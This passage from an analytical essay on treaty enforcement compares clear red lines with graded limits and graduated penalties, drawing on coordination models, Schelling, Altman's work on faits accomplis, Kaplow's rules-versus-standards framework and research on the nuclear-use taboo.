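Now suppose the breach is common knowledge. A state that expects the other nine to respond gets *b* − 3 by joining them, so a joint response is an equilibrium if *b* is at least 3. When *b* is between 3 and 7.5, a clear breach can produce a joint response but a graded one can't. If *b* is 5, for instance, the ten states could gain 2 each by acting together, but a state at the cut-off of a graded rule would expect to lose 1 by responding.

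The gap depends heavily on how many states a response needs.

| Responders needed out of ten | Chance of success at the cut-off | Lowest *b* for a graded breach | Lowest *b* if the breach is common knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 4.3 | 3 |
| 7 | 0.4 | 7.5 | 3 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 30 | 3 |

In this model, a clear line doesn't help a state that can succeed alone, but it helps enormously when a response needs all ten states. A clear line therefore matters much less for an agreement that one superpower can enforce alone than for one that depends on a broad coalition.

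More realistically, the benefit *b* grows with the size of the breach, because states gain more from stopping a large violation. Suppose the treaty sets a limit of 100 units and *b* is one-twentieth of the amount, so that a breach of exactly 100 gives a *b* of 5. The states can now sustain a cut-off, but only at about 150 units, where *b* reaches 7.5. A violator can therefore exceed the treaty limit by up to about 50 units without facing a joint response. Hoffman and colleagues find the same pattern with two countries, where the payoffs determine the only cut-off that can hold, regardless of which limit would be best for everyone.

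A clear rule can work without perfect common knowledge. Suppose an act is plainly forbidden and each of ten states independently has a 95 percent chance of detecting it, with no false alarms. A state that detects the act can be more than 99.9 percent sure that at least six of the other nine have also detected it, so *b* needs to be only slightly above 3.

False alarms are far more damaging when violations are rare. If one suspicious case in fifty is real and each state's private test is wrong 5 percent of the time, whether or not there was a violation, then a state with a positive result has only a 28 percent chance of being right. If it is wrong, almost all the other states will have negative results. With these numbers, the state would need a *b* of about 10.7 to respond, which is worse than under the graded rule. Few governments commit flagrant violations, so the true rate may be closer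 to one in fifty than to the one in five of the chemical-weapons example. This makes shared evidence about as important as a clear rule.

### What a clear line leaves unsettled

Even if a violation is common knowledge, it is still an equilibrium for every state to do nothing. If a state in the example expects the other nine to do nothing, it loses 3 by responding, no matter how large *b* is or how obvious the violation. Clarity makes a joint response possible but does not guarantee one, and governments have left clear violations unanswered.

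Some theorists would go further and call inaction the better prediction for many values of *b*. Common knowledge of the breach gives a government no information about what the others will do. A cautious foreign minister with no idea how many will respond might treat every number of responders as equally likely, which again gives a 0.4 chance of success and a required benefit of 7.5. The clear line lowers the requirement to 3 only for governments that already expect each other to act. That expectation has to come from something else, such as a past response, a public pledge or a penalty that the parties agreed on in advance.

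The other limit is that the example gives the benefit only to states that respond, and the two-country model likewise makes a country worse off if it stays out when the other acts. This fits some cases, since allies can shun a government that stays out, or a coalition can share confiscated assets among its members. But if sanctions stop a dangerous weapons program, every threatened country is safer, including those that kept trading with the violator.

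Suppose all ten states get *b* whenever at least seven respond. If eight or more are responding, any one of them can drop out, save its 3 and still get *b*, because at least seven remain. At exactly seven, each responder is needed and has no reason to drop out, provided *b* is at least 3, while the other three states free-ride. A joint response is still possible, but there are 120 ways to choose the seven, and every state would prefer to be one of the other three.

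A perfectly clear violation does not settle that quarrel. If the governments can't settle it, each might in effect decide at random, responding with the same probability as everyone else. A state is willing to do this only if its chance of being the decisive seventh responder, multiplied by *b*, equals its cost of 3. That chance is at most about 27 percent, so *b* has to be at least around 11. At that value each state responds two-thirds of the time, and the response still fails in about 44 percent of cases. Free-riding thus more than undoes the clear line's advantage, and any remedy has to address who responds and who bears the cost.

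### What people do in experiments

*Global Games with Strategic Substitutes* reports strong experimental support for the predictions of global games in general. In *The Emergence of Categorical Norms*, Yoeli, Dalkiran and colleagues used short stories and a game played for money to test a separate question, whether people punish by category.

In the study, 501 people in the United States and Canada read the stories. In one, a fictional country's police arrest and execute peaceful protest leaders, and the other members of the country's economic and military alliance consider sanctions. The number of people executed varied from one to ten, and a control group read that rumors of executions were unsubstantiated. Participants said whether the other members should publicly denounce the government. Going from no executions to one raised support for denunciation by 1.48 on the study's scale, while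 each additional execution raised support by 0.01, which is indistinguishable from zero.

Yoeli and colleagues also asked participants about the consequences of denouncing the government or staying silent. Participants thought that doing nothing would make future killings more likely. The number already killed had no detectable effect on this belief, or on how strongly they would favor another alliance member that denounced the government over one that did nothing. So participants seem to have expected other people to think in categories too, as the theory requires.

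A second story described an attack on a remote island with no resources and 1,000 to 10,000 inhabitants. Here the size of the violation did matter slightly. An attack on an island of 1,000 people raised support for defending it by 1.06 compared with the control story, and every further thousand inhabitants added 0.04. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 inhabitants therefore added about a third of the initial increase.

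These results fit the theory, but they are weaker evidence than they look. Each participant read only one version of each story, and someone who reads only about seven executions may give the number less weight than someone who can compare seven with two. Even one execution may also bring most people close to the strongest answer available, leaving little room for a stronger response to ten. Participants also gave up nothing by supporting sanctions in a questionnaire.

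The game addressed the last of these problems. The 578 participants read about a player who had chosen between a fair die, with three red sides and three black, and an unfair die, with five red sides and one black. Rolling black cost the player 25 cents, and rolling red cost a partner either 25 or 50 cents. Some participants could then spend up to 15 cents of their own to punish the player, who lost three cents for each cent spent. Others were told that they were the partner and could pay to leave the game before the roll.

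Choosing the unfair die increased both punishment and the willingness to pay to leave, but the amount at stake had a significantly larger effect on paying to leave than on punishment. Yoeli and colleagues expected this because leaving is a private decision, while people normally coordinate punishment. A more ordinary explanation is that people may pay more attention to amounts when the money is theirs, since those who could pay to leave were protecting their own money and those who could punish were reacting to a stranger's loss. A further test of whether the difference was specific to amounts, rather than also applying to unfairness, found no effect, though Yoeli and colleagues say the sample was too small to detect one.

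The survey experiment *Too Brutal for War* found more sensitivity to degree. It randomly varied the expected civilian deaths, the effectiveness and the weapon in hypothetical military strikes. The number of deaths influenced public support most, but the type of weapon also mattered a lot, and people often preferred a deadlier or less effective strike if it used a more accepted weapon. This suggests that ordinary people can respond to both amounts and categories when they see them together, although respondents were asked whether to support a strike, not whether to punish another government for one.

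None of these experiments closely resembles the enforcement of a treaty. The story about the protest leaders comes closest in subject, since it involves an alliance, a violation and a possible joint response, but its participants risked nothing and did not depend on each other. People did pay to punish in the punishment game, but each punisher acted alone and could be certain of having an effect, whereas a response in the ten-state example fails unless enough states join. A closer test would give several players slightly different readings of an offense, charge each player for responding, and make the response work only if most players joined. Some groups would face a ban and others a numerical limit, and in some groups the players who stayed out would share the benefit.

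## The case for graded limits and graded penalties

In the models, a clear line is better because governments find it easier to act together once someone has crossed it. But a clear line can also do harm before anyone crosses it, because governments that know exactly where the limit is know how much they can do without being punished.

### Working up to the limit

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring a license to export advanced AI chips to China. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, reports that the chipmaker Nvidia then modified its two leading chips to comply and sold the modified versions in China. The sales broke no rule, but the chips were still useful for training advanced AI.

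How much this matters depends on how much danger remains just below the limit. In *A Redline for Iran?*, Brewer and Miller recall President Biden's promise that Iran would never get a nuclear weapon while he was in office. If the limit is a finished weapon, a country can add centrifuges, enrich uranium and stockpile it without crossing the limit, and by then the last step may be short. Biden's envoy, Robert Malley, later said that the United States would not "sit idly by" if Iran's advances got "too close for comfort". That standard is graded, and it covers much of the activity that a limit at the finished weapon would allow.

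Vague limits can also deter, because a state that doesn't know where the limit is has to keep further away from it. Schelling made this point in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of *Arms and Influence*. He thought that when a country can't define its commitments in every detail, it may help to have a reputation for sometimes reacting when it didn't have to, which he compared to "an occasional booby trap placed at random".

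This may work for a superpower that decides alone. It is much less promising for a coalition, because whatever makes the response hard for a violator to predict also makes the members unsure of each other. A coalition does better to set a clear limit well short of the danger, as the consultants of 1946 did with uranium mines, so that a country just within the limit is still far from having a bomb. But such an early limit also forbids a lot of harmless conduct, such as running a mine that would only ever have supplied power stations.

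### What rules and standards cost

Louis Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) gives the standard economic account of this trade-off. It distinguishes rules from standards by when their content is settled. Lawmakers settle the content of a rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, before anyone acts, while a court settles the content of a standard, such as "drive safely", afterwards. Rules take more effort to write because somebody has to work out the right answer in advance. Standards take more effort to apply, both for people deciding what to do and for the court that judges them.

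Kaplow (2012), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, separates how precise a law is from when its content is fixed. Even a graded limit, such as a cap on enrichment, is a rule in his sense if the parties choose the number beforehand, so a distinction based on timing isn't quite the same as the one between a clear line and a graded limit.

His framework gives treaty drafters a reason to prefer standards. If a rule costs 100 to write and 1 per use, while a standard costs 10 to write and 4 per use, the rule becomes cheaper only after 30 uses. Traffic police reach that number in a day, but states might seriously breach a treaty only once in a decade. Drafters would then waste effort by working out in advance exactly what counts as a breach.

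Rules also work poorly when cases vary. A flat ban on enrichment plants applies equally to a laboratory with a few centrifuges and a factory with thousands. The drafters could write exceptions for research, but every exception makes the rule harder to write and gives an accused government another term to dispute.

The calculation changes without a court, because Kaplow's standard gets its content from a judge whose ruling settles the matter, while the parties to a treaty usually judge for themselves. If ten governments each have to assess every case, three cases require 30 applications of the standard. That extra work matters less than the risk that the governments will reach different conclusions and fail to respond together. Writing a rule takes more effort, but it gives the parties a common answer, which domestic courts provide even under a standard. The parties could instead set up a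 tribunal and agree to accept its findings. A standard might then work nearly as well as a rule, provided the tribunal was quick.

### When the rule measures the wrong thing

Rules often forbid something easy to observe instead of the thing people fear. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* calls these substitutes proxies and describes how they fail. A rule can be overinclusive, catching harmless conduct, or underinclusive, missing harmful conduct. A proxy that works well at first can also become less closely tied to the danger as technology changes.

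US export controls on supercomputers are an extreme case. In 1991 the government defined a supercomputer as one that could exceed 195 million theoretical operations per second. As ordinary computers got faster, it raised the limit to 1,500 million in 1994, 7,000 million in 1996 and 12,300 million in 1999. Three more increases in 2000 brought it to 85,000 million, more than 400 times the 1991 figure. By the late 1990s buyers could also link ordinary computers into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers, so no number would have kept the controls effective. The government kept using the same measure until 2006. Limits on the computing power used to train AI face the same difficulty.

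Qualitative lines can fail in this way as well. In the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to place no nuclear weapons in orbit around the Earth. This limit was clear, but it covered only weapons in orbit, and the Soviet Union developed a missile that entered an orbital path and came down before completing a full circuit. According to *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an object is not "in orbit" until it has gone around once, so the system was lawful, even though it could evade American early-warning radar.

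A standard based on the danger itself doesn't drift in this way. Lebovic (2016), in *Red Lines and Green Lights*, criticizes early efforts to stop an Iranian bomb for concentrating too much on setting a red line. He sees a similar preference for tangible indicators in Cold War debates, which focused on force levels and treaty loopholes and neglected what the Soviet Union wanted. President Obama's red line for Iran was "no Iranian nuclear weapon", while Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, wanted "no Iranian nuclear weapons capability". Hymans and Gratias argue that Netanyahu's line relies on a proxy, because it implicitly treats a "significant quantity" of highly enriched uranium, roughly enough for one bomb, as equivalent to a bomb.

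Lebovic is surely right that a government's aims matter more than its stock of uranium, but a coalition may take a long time to agree on what those aims are if it insists on doing so before acting.

The more practical answer is to fix the proxy, and how quickly that can happen depends on who has to consent. The Commerce Department could act alone. It announced a ban on the modified Nvidia chips in October 2023, a year after its first rule, and the ban took effect in less than a week. The Commerce Secretary said that if companies redesigned a chip around the new limit, "I'm going to control it the very next day". A ban on fractional orbital missiles needed Soviet agreement, which came only in 1979, twelve years after the Outer Space Treaty, and in the meantime the United States had to extend its warning systems.

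Drafters can reduce the need for repairs by choosing a proxy that changes slowly. A nuclear bomb still requires uranium or plutonium, whereas the meaning of "powerful computer" changes every few years. Drafters can also let a technical body update definitions without a new treaty. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* recommends regular reviews and a clause stating the rule's purpose, though it concedes that there is little empirical evidence on whether such clauses work. Frequent updates can also weaken a limit. It becomes a focal point partly because people remember it, and few people will remember one that officials have raised six times in seven years.

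### A heavy penalty for a small breach

Even if a treaty's limit is set in the right place, a government may exceed it only slightly. If the treaty prescribes a severe penalty for any breach, the other governments have to decide whether they want to impose it.

Schelling thought countries usually wouldn't carry out a drastic threat over a minor violation, and that the violator would know this. He wrote that if the United States could convince the Soviet Union that it would start a general war over every minor infraction, it could forbid whatever it liked. But the Soviets would expect it to think again and offer "one more chance". No country goes to war the first time a few drunken soldiers wander across its border. Schelling concluded that every commitment has a threshold below which it doesn't operate, and that even this threshold is usually unclear. He also noted that tanks are poor at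 riot control because the threat of using them is too drastic to be believed, so they carried a mildly electric bumper to keep people off.

A fixed penalty also does not deter a government from making a violation worse. If one illegal centrifuge brings total sanctions, a government that has installed one faces no further penalty for installing a thousand.

Communities that share a resource have often dealt with both problems by starting with small penalties. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied villages and irrigation groups that had managed their pastures, forests and canals for generations. They typically used *graduated sanctions*, with a light penalty for a first or minor offense and heavier ones for serious or repeated offenses. A farmer who takes water out of turn may pay a small fine at first, and may eventually lose access to the canal for doing it repeatedly. A small fine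 is easy for neighbors to impose, and it shows the offender that somebody is watching without driving away a person who made an honest mistake.

Ostrom's evidence comes largely from comparing cases. The arrangements that lasted were more likely to have graduated sanctions than those that failed. This makes it plausible that graduated sanctions help, but it doesn't prove it. Arrangements in close-knit villages might have lasted anyway, and those villages may be the ones that can safely be lenient. Neighbors also meet every day, so they can punish someone who refuses to help with enforcement more easily than governments can.

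Graduated sanctions depend on having another chance to respond if the first penalty fails. A village can give a farmer who steals water a small fine and see whether he does it again, because it can tolerate losing the water in the meantime. But if a government completes a nuclear weapon while other states are trying a mild penalty, a harsher one would come too late to prevent it.

So graded penalties can work only at the stages of a breach that others can still reverse, and only if those stages last long enough. Suppose governments have the year's warning that the consultants of 1946 expected, and need three months to agree on a round of sanctions and six more to see whether it works. Only one round fits into the year, so it has to be severe enough to have a good chance of succeeding. Where a single violation could be decisive, as Emery-Xu and colleagues fear for AI, there may not be time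 for even one round.

### Advancing in slices

Graded limits have their own weakness, which is that people can get past them in small steps. Schelling supposed a child must have discovered this. In his example, a parent tells a child not to go in the water, so the child sits on the bank with only his feet in, which doesn't yet count as being "in" the water. Then he stands up, and no more of him is wet than before. He wades about without going deeper, then goes a little deeper, arguing that it averages out, and soon the parent is calling to him not to swim out of sight.

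This is called salami tactics. Schelling thought it works best where there is no sharp qualitative division between a minor transgression and a major affront. An intruder can also pretend each step was an accident. If somebody objects, he apologizes and withdraws, and if nobody does, the step becomes a precedent.

A government may tolerate a series of small violations because each one does less harm than a full response would. Suppose the government loses 1 from each violation and 3 from responding. It loses less each time by letting the violation pass, but after ten violations it has lost 10. It would do better to respond to the first, but only if it is fairly sure that more will follow, and the violator will insist that there will be no more.

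In the same example, if the government can reverse a single step with a mild penalty and loses only half a unit by imposing it, it should do so at once. Salami tactics are therefore a strong argument against graded limits, but they favor graduated penalties, because a government with only drastic penalties has no suitable response to a small step.

*Salami Tactics* (2021) defines the term as the repeated use of limited *faits accomplis* to gain influence. In *Is the Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence*, the political scientist Dan Altman (2018) defines a fait accompli as taking a limited gain without permission and hoping that the adversary will relent. He compares it to a robber who grabs a wallet instead of demanding it or shooting the owner, and bets that the owner won't fight to get it back.

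States have mostly taken territory in this way. *Wanna Conquer Some Territory?* (The National Interest, 2018) reports that Altman counted 112 successful land grabs by fait accompli between 1918 and 2016, but only 13 cases in which a public threat made a state hand over territory. *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis* (Altman, 2015) found that two-thirds of all land grabs since 1918 targeted a gray area, either an ambiguous border or an island awkwardly placed between two countries. Altman's case studies of the Berlin blockade of 1948–49 and the Cuban missile crisis describe governments looking for gaps in each other's red lines so they could advance without firing on anyone.

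These figures support the case for clear lines, with some reservations. Measuring how much a gray area raises the risk would require knowing how many ambiguous borders and islands have never been attacked. The data also can't show how many land grabs a clear line prevented. And a third of the grabs took territory that was not in a gray area, so clear lines did not always prevent them.

The figures on islands are even less encouraging. Altman's 2018 slides count 36 seizures of islands since 1918, and only one, in the Falklands, led to war. A landing on an island is a discrete and visible act, even where the island's ownership is disputed, yet Altman adds that no third party fired a shot to defend the victim during that century. Third parties may have helped through sanctions or diplomacy.

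Altman's more recent work suggests why a clear rule may not be enough. The Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026) announces his book *Taking Territory*, which draws on 175 attempts at conquest between 1918 and 2024. Large conquests have become rarer since 1945, but small seizures have continued. States used to start a war and then occupy large areas, whereas now they more often seize a small area and try to avoid a war. The United Nations Charter forbids the use of force against any state's territory, with no exception for small pieces. But states that break this rule seem to expect the response to depend on how much they take, and they often expect none for a small piece. Salami tactics can work against a flat prohibition if the only serious penalty is a war that nobody wants to fight over an islet.

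Altman accordingly warns that a clearly declared policy "is no panacea". He often prefers a *tripwire*, a small force stationed where an attacker can't take the territory without also attacking the force, as in West Berlin. The attacker then has to commit a large violation to make a small gain. The other side may, however, see the deployment itself as a provocation. Still, the token international guard that the consultants of 1946 proposed for atomic plants might have served as a tripwire, because a government would have had to overpower or expel the guard to seize a plant. In *When Redlines Fail*, Altman and Powers (2022) likewise caution that an adversary can ignore a red line, though they don't think governments should give up red lines.

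### Definition and response are separate choices

The parties to an agreement have to decide how to define a violation and how to respond to one. The definition can be clear or graded, and the response can be one fixed penalty or penalties that increase. Any definition can be combined with any response, but people who argue about red lines often treat the two decisions as one.

| Definition | Response | Example |
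|---|---|---|
| Clear | Fixed | Kennedy's warning about missiles launched from Cuba, 1962 |
| Graded | Fixed | The American commitment to Quemoy in the 1950s |
| Graded | Graduated | US antitrust law |
| Clear | Graduated | Truman's cut-off of supplies to French forces, 1945 |

In October 1962 President Kennedy announced that the United States would treat any nuclear missile launched from Cuba against any country in the Western Hemisphere as a Soviet attack, requiring "a full retaliatory response". Schelling noted that this contradicted the administration's policy of proportionate retaliation, but he didn't find it entirely incredible. The threat was easier to believe because the forbidden act was so grave. A threat of full retaliation for smuggling a single crate of missile parts would have been hard to believe.

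Quemoy is an island near the Chinese coast that the Nationalist government on Formosa (Taiwan) held against the Communists. The United States said it might help defend Quemoy, depending on whether it interpreted an attack as part of an assault on Formosa or a prelude to one. War therefore depended on a judgment about Chinese intentions, and Schelling thought the commitment was unpersuasive. For a coalition, this would be the worst of the four combinations, because the members would have to agree on an uncertain judgment while knowing that agreement meant war.

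American antitrust law forbids contracts "in restraint of trade" and leaves courts to decide how much restraint is too much. A company that loses a private suit pays three times the damage it caused, so the penalty, like the offense, is a matter of degree. This works fairly well because a court decides both the offense and the penalty, and the company has to obey. Treaty parties rarely have such a court.

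In 1945 French troops under Charles de Gaulle occupied the Aosta Valley in northern Italy, contrary to Allied plans. They were clearly there without permission. The French called their intended annexation a "minor frontier adjustment" and said they would treat any attempt to remove them as a hostile act. Rather than attack, President Truman told de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until it withdrew, and this worked. The first day without supplies did little harm, but the pressure grew with every day the French stayed. This case was unusually easy because France depended entirely on those supplies and Truman could act without other governments.

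A clear definition with graduated penalties looks like the best starting point for a treaty that relies on many governments. The parties can agree that a small violation is a violation without committing themselves to a war over it. To keep them from arguing about the penalty instead, the treaty would have to list in advance a few penalties that differ widely in severity and name the act that triggers each one. A serious offense need not start with the lightest penalty. A late declaration might bring a warning, while a working enrichment plant could bring the heaviest sanctions immediately, since the other governments might not get a second chance to impose them.

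## What the nuclear-use taboo shows about restraint and about enforcement

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, although nuclear powers have fought many wars since and lost some. The *nuclear-use taboo* is the widely shared belief that using nuclear weapons in war is forbidden, whatever their size. The taboo is probably the best real-world evidence that a simple, all-or-nothing line can hold between states that agree on little else. But it is much weaker evidence that governments would punish others for crossing the line.

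### How the line formed

The taboo against using nuclear weapons did not exist in 1945. Tannenwald's *Stigmatizing the Bomb* (2005) reports that about 86 percent of Americans surveyed shortly after the war approved of the atomic bombings of Japan. The US Air Force's early plans for another war included dropping atomic bombs on enemy cities. The restraint on poison gas in the Second World War offered a precedent for not using the bomb. When reports of radiation deaths arrived from Japan, American officials began to worry that the bomb would be compared to gas, and the War Department tried to play the reports down.

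Nuclear weapons gradually became a category of their own. President Truman gave custody of the bombs to a civilian commission rather than the armed forces. In 1948 a United Nations commission defined "weapons of mass destruction" to include atomic weapons along with lethal chemical and biological ones. Hydrogen bomb tests in the mid-1950s spread radioactive fallout and set off protests in North America, Western Europe and Japan. Around the same time, American polls began to show majorities against using nuclear weapons first.

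The Eisenhower administration worked against the taboo. In February 1953 the Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, told the National Security Council that the United States should break down the "false distinction" between atomic and other weapons. In October he said that "we must manage to remove the taboo from the use of these weapons". The government then adopted a policy of treating atomic weapons "as available for use as other munitions".

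Dulles had a point, because the physical difference between nuclear and conventional weapons was disappearing. Schelling's Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years* (2005), notes that by the end of Eisenhower's presidency engineers could make nuclear weapons less powerful than the largest conventional explosives. The campaign failed anyway. Tannenwald quotes Dulles conceding in May 1957 that world opinion was not ready for nuclear weapons in local wars, and that using them would make the United States look like "a ruthless military power, as was Germany earlier".

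In September 1964 President Johnson publicly rejected Dulles's view. "There is no such thing as a conventional nuclear weapon," he said, and using one after "19 peril-filled years" without nuclear use would be "a political decision of the highest order". Schelling was particularly struck by the nineteen years. Johnson was treating past restraint as an investment that using even one small bomb could destroy.

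Schelling recalls two answers to the question of what would be so bad about using a small nuclear bomb against a submarine far out at sea. Some people thought that anyone who had to ask wouldn't understand the answer. Others argued, much as Schelling had about gas, that there was no natural place to stop after the first nuclear weapon was used.

Schelling himself once proposed selective nuclear strikes in a war over Berlin, in a memo that President Kennedy read in July 1961 (Gavin 2026, *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*). The strikes would be meant to frighten the Soviet leaders, not to win the battle. Paul Nitze, a senior defense official, later objected that if the Americans used three weapons, the Soviets might use six and the Americans then twelve, until somebody decided that the point was to strike first with everything.

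Keeping the threshold clear meant giving up some things that might have been useful. The neutron bomb was a small weapon designed to kill people with radiation but do comparatively little damage to buildings. Its opponents feared that commanders would be tempted to use it where they would not consider other nuclear weapons, and President Carter did not put it into production. Arms controllers also opposed using nuclear explosions to dig canals and harbors. In the 1970s somebody proposed generating electricity by setting off tiny thermonuclear bombs in underground caverns, and Schelling saw experts dismiss the idea unanimously, without argument. Allowing harmless explosions would have made more sense case by case, but people would have become used to nuclear explosions.

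Tannenwald accepts that a total ban may have been a focal point, but she objects that focal points aren't natural. Protesters, non-nuclear states and Soviet propagandists all worked to put nuclear weapons in a separate category, against the wishes of the strongest nuclear power. This is a fair correction to Schelling's argument but doesn't replace it. Politics helps explain why people came to see nuclear weapons as a single category, but the limit settled at zero partly because there was no other stopping place. The process took at least fifteen years, and a new prohibition might not have that many quiet years to become familiar. Tannenwald also thinks the process might have gone quite differently if Eisenhower had been president before Truman.

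### Ten occasions without use

In his lecture, Schelling mentions about ten occasions on which a nuclear power might have used the bomb, three of them in the Korean War. American and South Korean troops nearly lost their last foothold around Pusan in 1950, Chinese armies then drove them back from the north, and a bloody war of attrition continued during the truce talks. In December 1950, after the Chinese had attacked, Britain's prime minister, Clement Attlee, flew to Washington to plead with Truman not to use nuclear weapons. Schelling mistakenly connects this visit with Pusan.

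In 1954 American officials discussed using three small atomic bombs to save the French garrison at Dien Bien Phu in Indochina. During the crisis over Quemoy the following year, the United States conspicuously shipped nuclear artillery to Taiwan. The Chinese didn't invade, but Schelling thinks Dulles may have seen a superb opportunity to make nuclear weapons respectable, because nuclear shells fired at an invasion fleet would have killed no civilians.

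Later, more countries fought wars without using nuclear weapons. The United States did not use them in Vietnam, nor did Israel against the Egyptian beachheads at the Suez Canal in 1973. The Soviet Union lost a long war in Afghanistan without using them. Britain fought for the Falklands in 1982 and the United States fought Iraq in 1991, also without using them.

The count of ten occasions without nuclear use can't alone exclude a fairly high risk on each one. If each occasion had an independent 20 percent chance of ending in nuclear use, all ten would still pass without it about 11 percent of the time. At 26 percent, they would do so about 5 percent of the time. The real occasions were not equally tempting, and they were not independent, because each one that passed made the next use harder to justify. Even so, the record does not prove that the taboo will never be broken.

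As Schelling points out, the possible target in each of these cases had no nuclear weapons. Fear of direct nuclear retaliation therefore can't fully explain the restraint.

### Taboo, tradition or deterrence

Tannenwald distinguishes the taboo, a belief that first use of nuclear weapons is wrong, from the behavior of not using them. The belief's moral core is that it is wrong to kill the innocent or to destroy far more than a war requires. She argues that leaders came to feel this as an obligation, and that those who didn't share it still had to reckon with people who did. In an earlier article, *The Nuclear Taboo* (Tannenwald 1999), she called the usual explanation, deterrence, "either wrong or incomplete".

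In *Taboo or Tradition*, the political scientist T. V. Paul (2010) agrees that deterrence is not enough but thinks "taboo" is too strong a word. He argues that a real taboo forbids people even to discuss breaking it, whereas nuclear states have written strategies for using their weapons and have considered using them in many crises. He prefers to call non-use a tradition. Leaders know how horrifying a nuclear attack would be, so they expect it to ruin their country's reputation, which deters them. *Containing the Atom*, an article about Nitze, similarly finds that policy-makers like him could threaten nuclear retaliation while making use very hard to justify.

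Skeptics can explain much of the record of nuclear non-use without a taboo. In the early years, bombs were scarce and the armed forces weren't always ready to use them. Some non-nuclear countries had nuclear-armed allies, as China had the Soviet Union during the Korean War. Scott Sagan, whose argument Tannenwald discusses, attributes non-use more to material factors and worry about setting a precedent than to a moral prohibition.

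| Explanation | Why leaders hold back | Evidence that would favor it |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo | They believe that use is wrong | They dismiss a militarily useful option even when they expect no penalty |
| Tradition | They fear for their reputation and the precedent | They discuss the option and reject it because of how others would react |
| Deterrence or lack of usefulness | They fear retaliation or would gain little | They use the weapon once it would clearly help and nobody could retaliate |

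The American documents of the 1950s fit Paul's account fairly well. Dulles did not think nuclear weapons were wrong, and he complained in private about a restriction he wanted to remove, so he had little reason to invent it. Tannenwald reports something similar about President Nixon, who discussed using a nuclear weapon on North Vietnam with Henry Kissinger, although both knew that other people's beliefs constrained them.

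Some leaders seem to have had moral objections. Truman stopped further atomic bombing the day after Nagasaki and told his cabinet that the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was too horrible. Dean Rusk, Secretary of State in the 1960s, wrote that his country would have worn "the mark of Cain" if it had used the bomb. The evidence is thinner for other countries. Schelling believed that Soviet leaders would not even have considered using nuclear weapons in Afghanistan, but he inferred this from never having read or heard any public discussion of it, and the Soviet government did not usually discuss its war plans publicly.

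Small, accurate nuclear weapons could help to distinguish between two explanations for leaders' restraint. If leaders object mainly to killing civilians, they should object less to using a low-yield weapon against a remote bunker. If they object to crossing a line that has held since 1945, the weapon's size and target should make little difference.

Which of these accounts is right affects what the taboo implies for enforcement. A leader who holds back out of conscience would do so without enforcement, so his restraint doesn't show whether other governments would respond to a violation. Restraint based on what others might do is closer to restraint under a treaty. But Dulles feared that the United States would lose its good name and the support of its allies, and he does not seem to have worried about a coalition imposing sanctions on it.

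### What survey experiments add

Washington Monthly's *Americans Don't Think That Using Nuclear Weapons Is a Taboo* (2011) gives a simple test. If people regard an act such as cannibalism as taboo, it should be hard to change their minds by telling them that it has become more useful.

In *Atomic Aversion*, Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) tested this with a survey experiment that compared Americans' attitudes toward nuclear and conventional strikes on important targets. Willingness to use nuclear weapons rose dramatically when they offered a military advantage. People who still opposed using them seemed to do so mainly because they feared a precedent that would lead other states to use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies. That fear is more a reason to protect a useful threshold, as Schelling did, than a sign that they found nuclear use unthinkable.

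*Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (Sagan and Valentino 2017) found much the same result with a harsher scenario. Americans were asked to imagine a war with Iran in which a nuclear attack could spare American troops. A majority put protecting the troops and winning the war ahead of sparing foreign civilians, even when the attack would kill millions of them.

Results from other countries vary with the target. Schwartz (2024), reviewing this research in *When Foreign Countries Push the Button*, reports that the American pattern largely holds in Britain, France and Israel. In Russia, people were significantly more likely to disapprove of a nuclear attack than of a conventional one in a war with NATO in the Baltics. Majorities in the United States and South Korea opposed using nuclear weapons first against Russia or North Korea, even after those countries had made nuclear threats. But the Russian,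 American and South Korean respondents were all considering an enemy that could retaliate with nuclear weapons, so they may have been thinking of their own safety.

Schwartz's own experiments are more relevant to enforcement because they tested how people judge nuclear use by another country. He ran three in the United States and one in India, and varied which country carried out the attack. If people objected to the forbidden act itself, support should have been low whichever country attacked.

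He found high support whichever country used the weapon. People were no less likely to approve of an attack by an ally or partner than of one by their own government, and no more likely to call it unethical. Support was lower when the attacker was neither ally nor partner, but so was support for conventional attacks, so this gap seems to reflect dislike of the country more than of the weapon.

If governments judge as these respondents did, a violator's friends will tend to excuse even an unambiguous violation. In the ten-state example, everyone who learned of a clear breach interpreted it the same way. But Schwartz's results suggest that people may agree that a nuclear weapon exploded and still disagree about whether anyone did wrong. If a response needs seven of the ten states, four friends of the violator can prevent it.

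There is also some evidence that the American public would accept a nuclear response to the use of other forbidden weapons. Paul cites a 2002 Washington Post and ABC News poll, taken before the invasion of Iraq, in which six in ten Americans found a nuclear response acceptable if Saddam Hussein ordered chemical or biological attacks on American troops.

These are all opinions about hypothetical wars, which is a serious limitation. Gelpi and Assaf (2020) object that such scenarios lack real political stakes, so their experiment, run before the 2016 election, used Donald Trump's actual statements on nuclear weapons. *Nuclear Shibboleths* adds that recent research has focused more on new methods than on new theory. Opinions are also easy to change. According to Schwartz's review, support for nuclear use falls when people hear political leaders oppose it or read a vivid account of what the attack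 would do to civilians. After a real attack, people would encounter many such statements and accounts.

Surveys suggest that many voters wouldn't punish a leader for using a nuclear weapon, but they can't show whether a leader would want to use one. Presidents also hear from generals and allies, and have to think about the next war as well as the current one. Eisenhower, who had thought a great deal about using nuclear weapons, told an adviser in 1958 that the weapons were not as powerful as world opinion. The surveys also don't show what a government would sacrifice to punish a foreign violator.

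### Reactions to Russian threats since 2022

Russia's war against Ukraine comes closest to testing how governments react together. Within days of the invasion in February 2022, President Putin announced a special alert for Russia's nuclear forces. In September he threatened to use every available means to defend Russian territory and said he wasn't bluffing.

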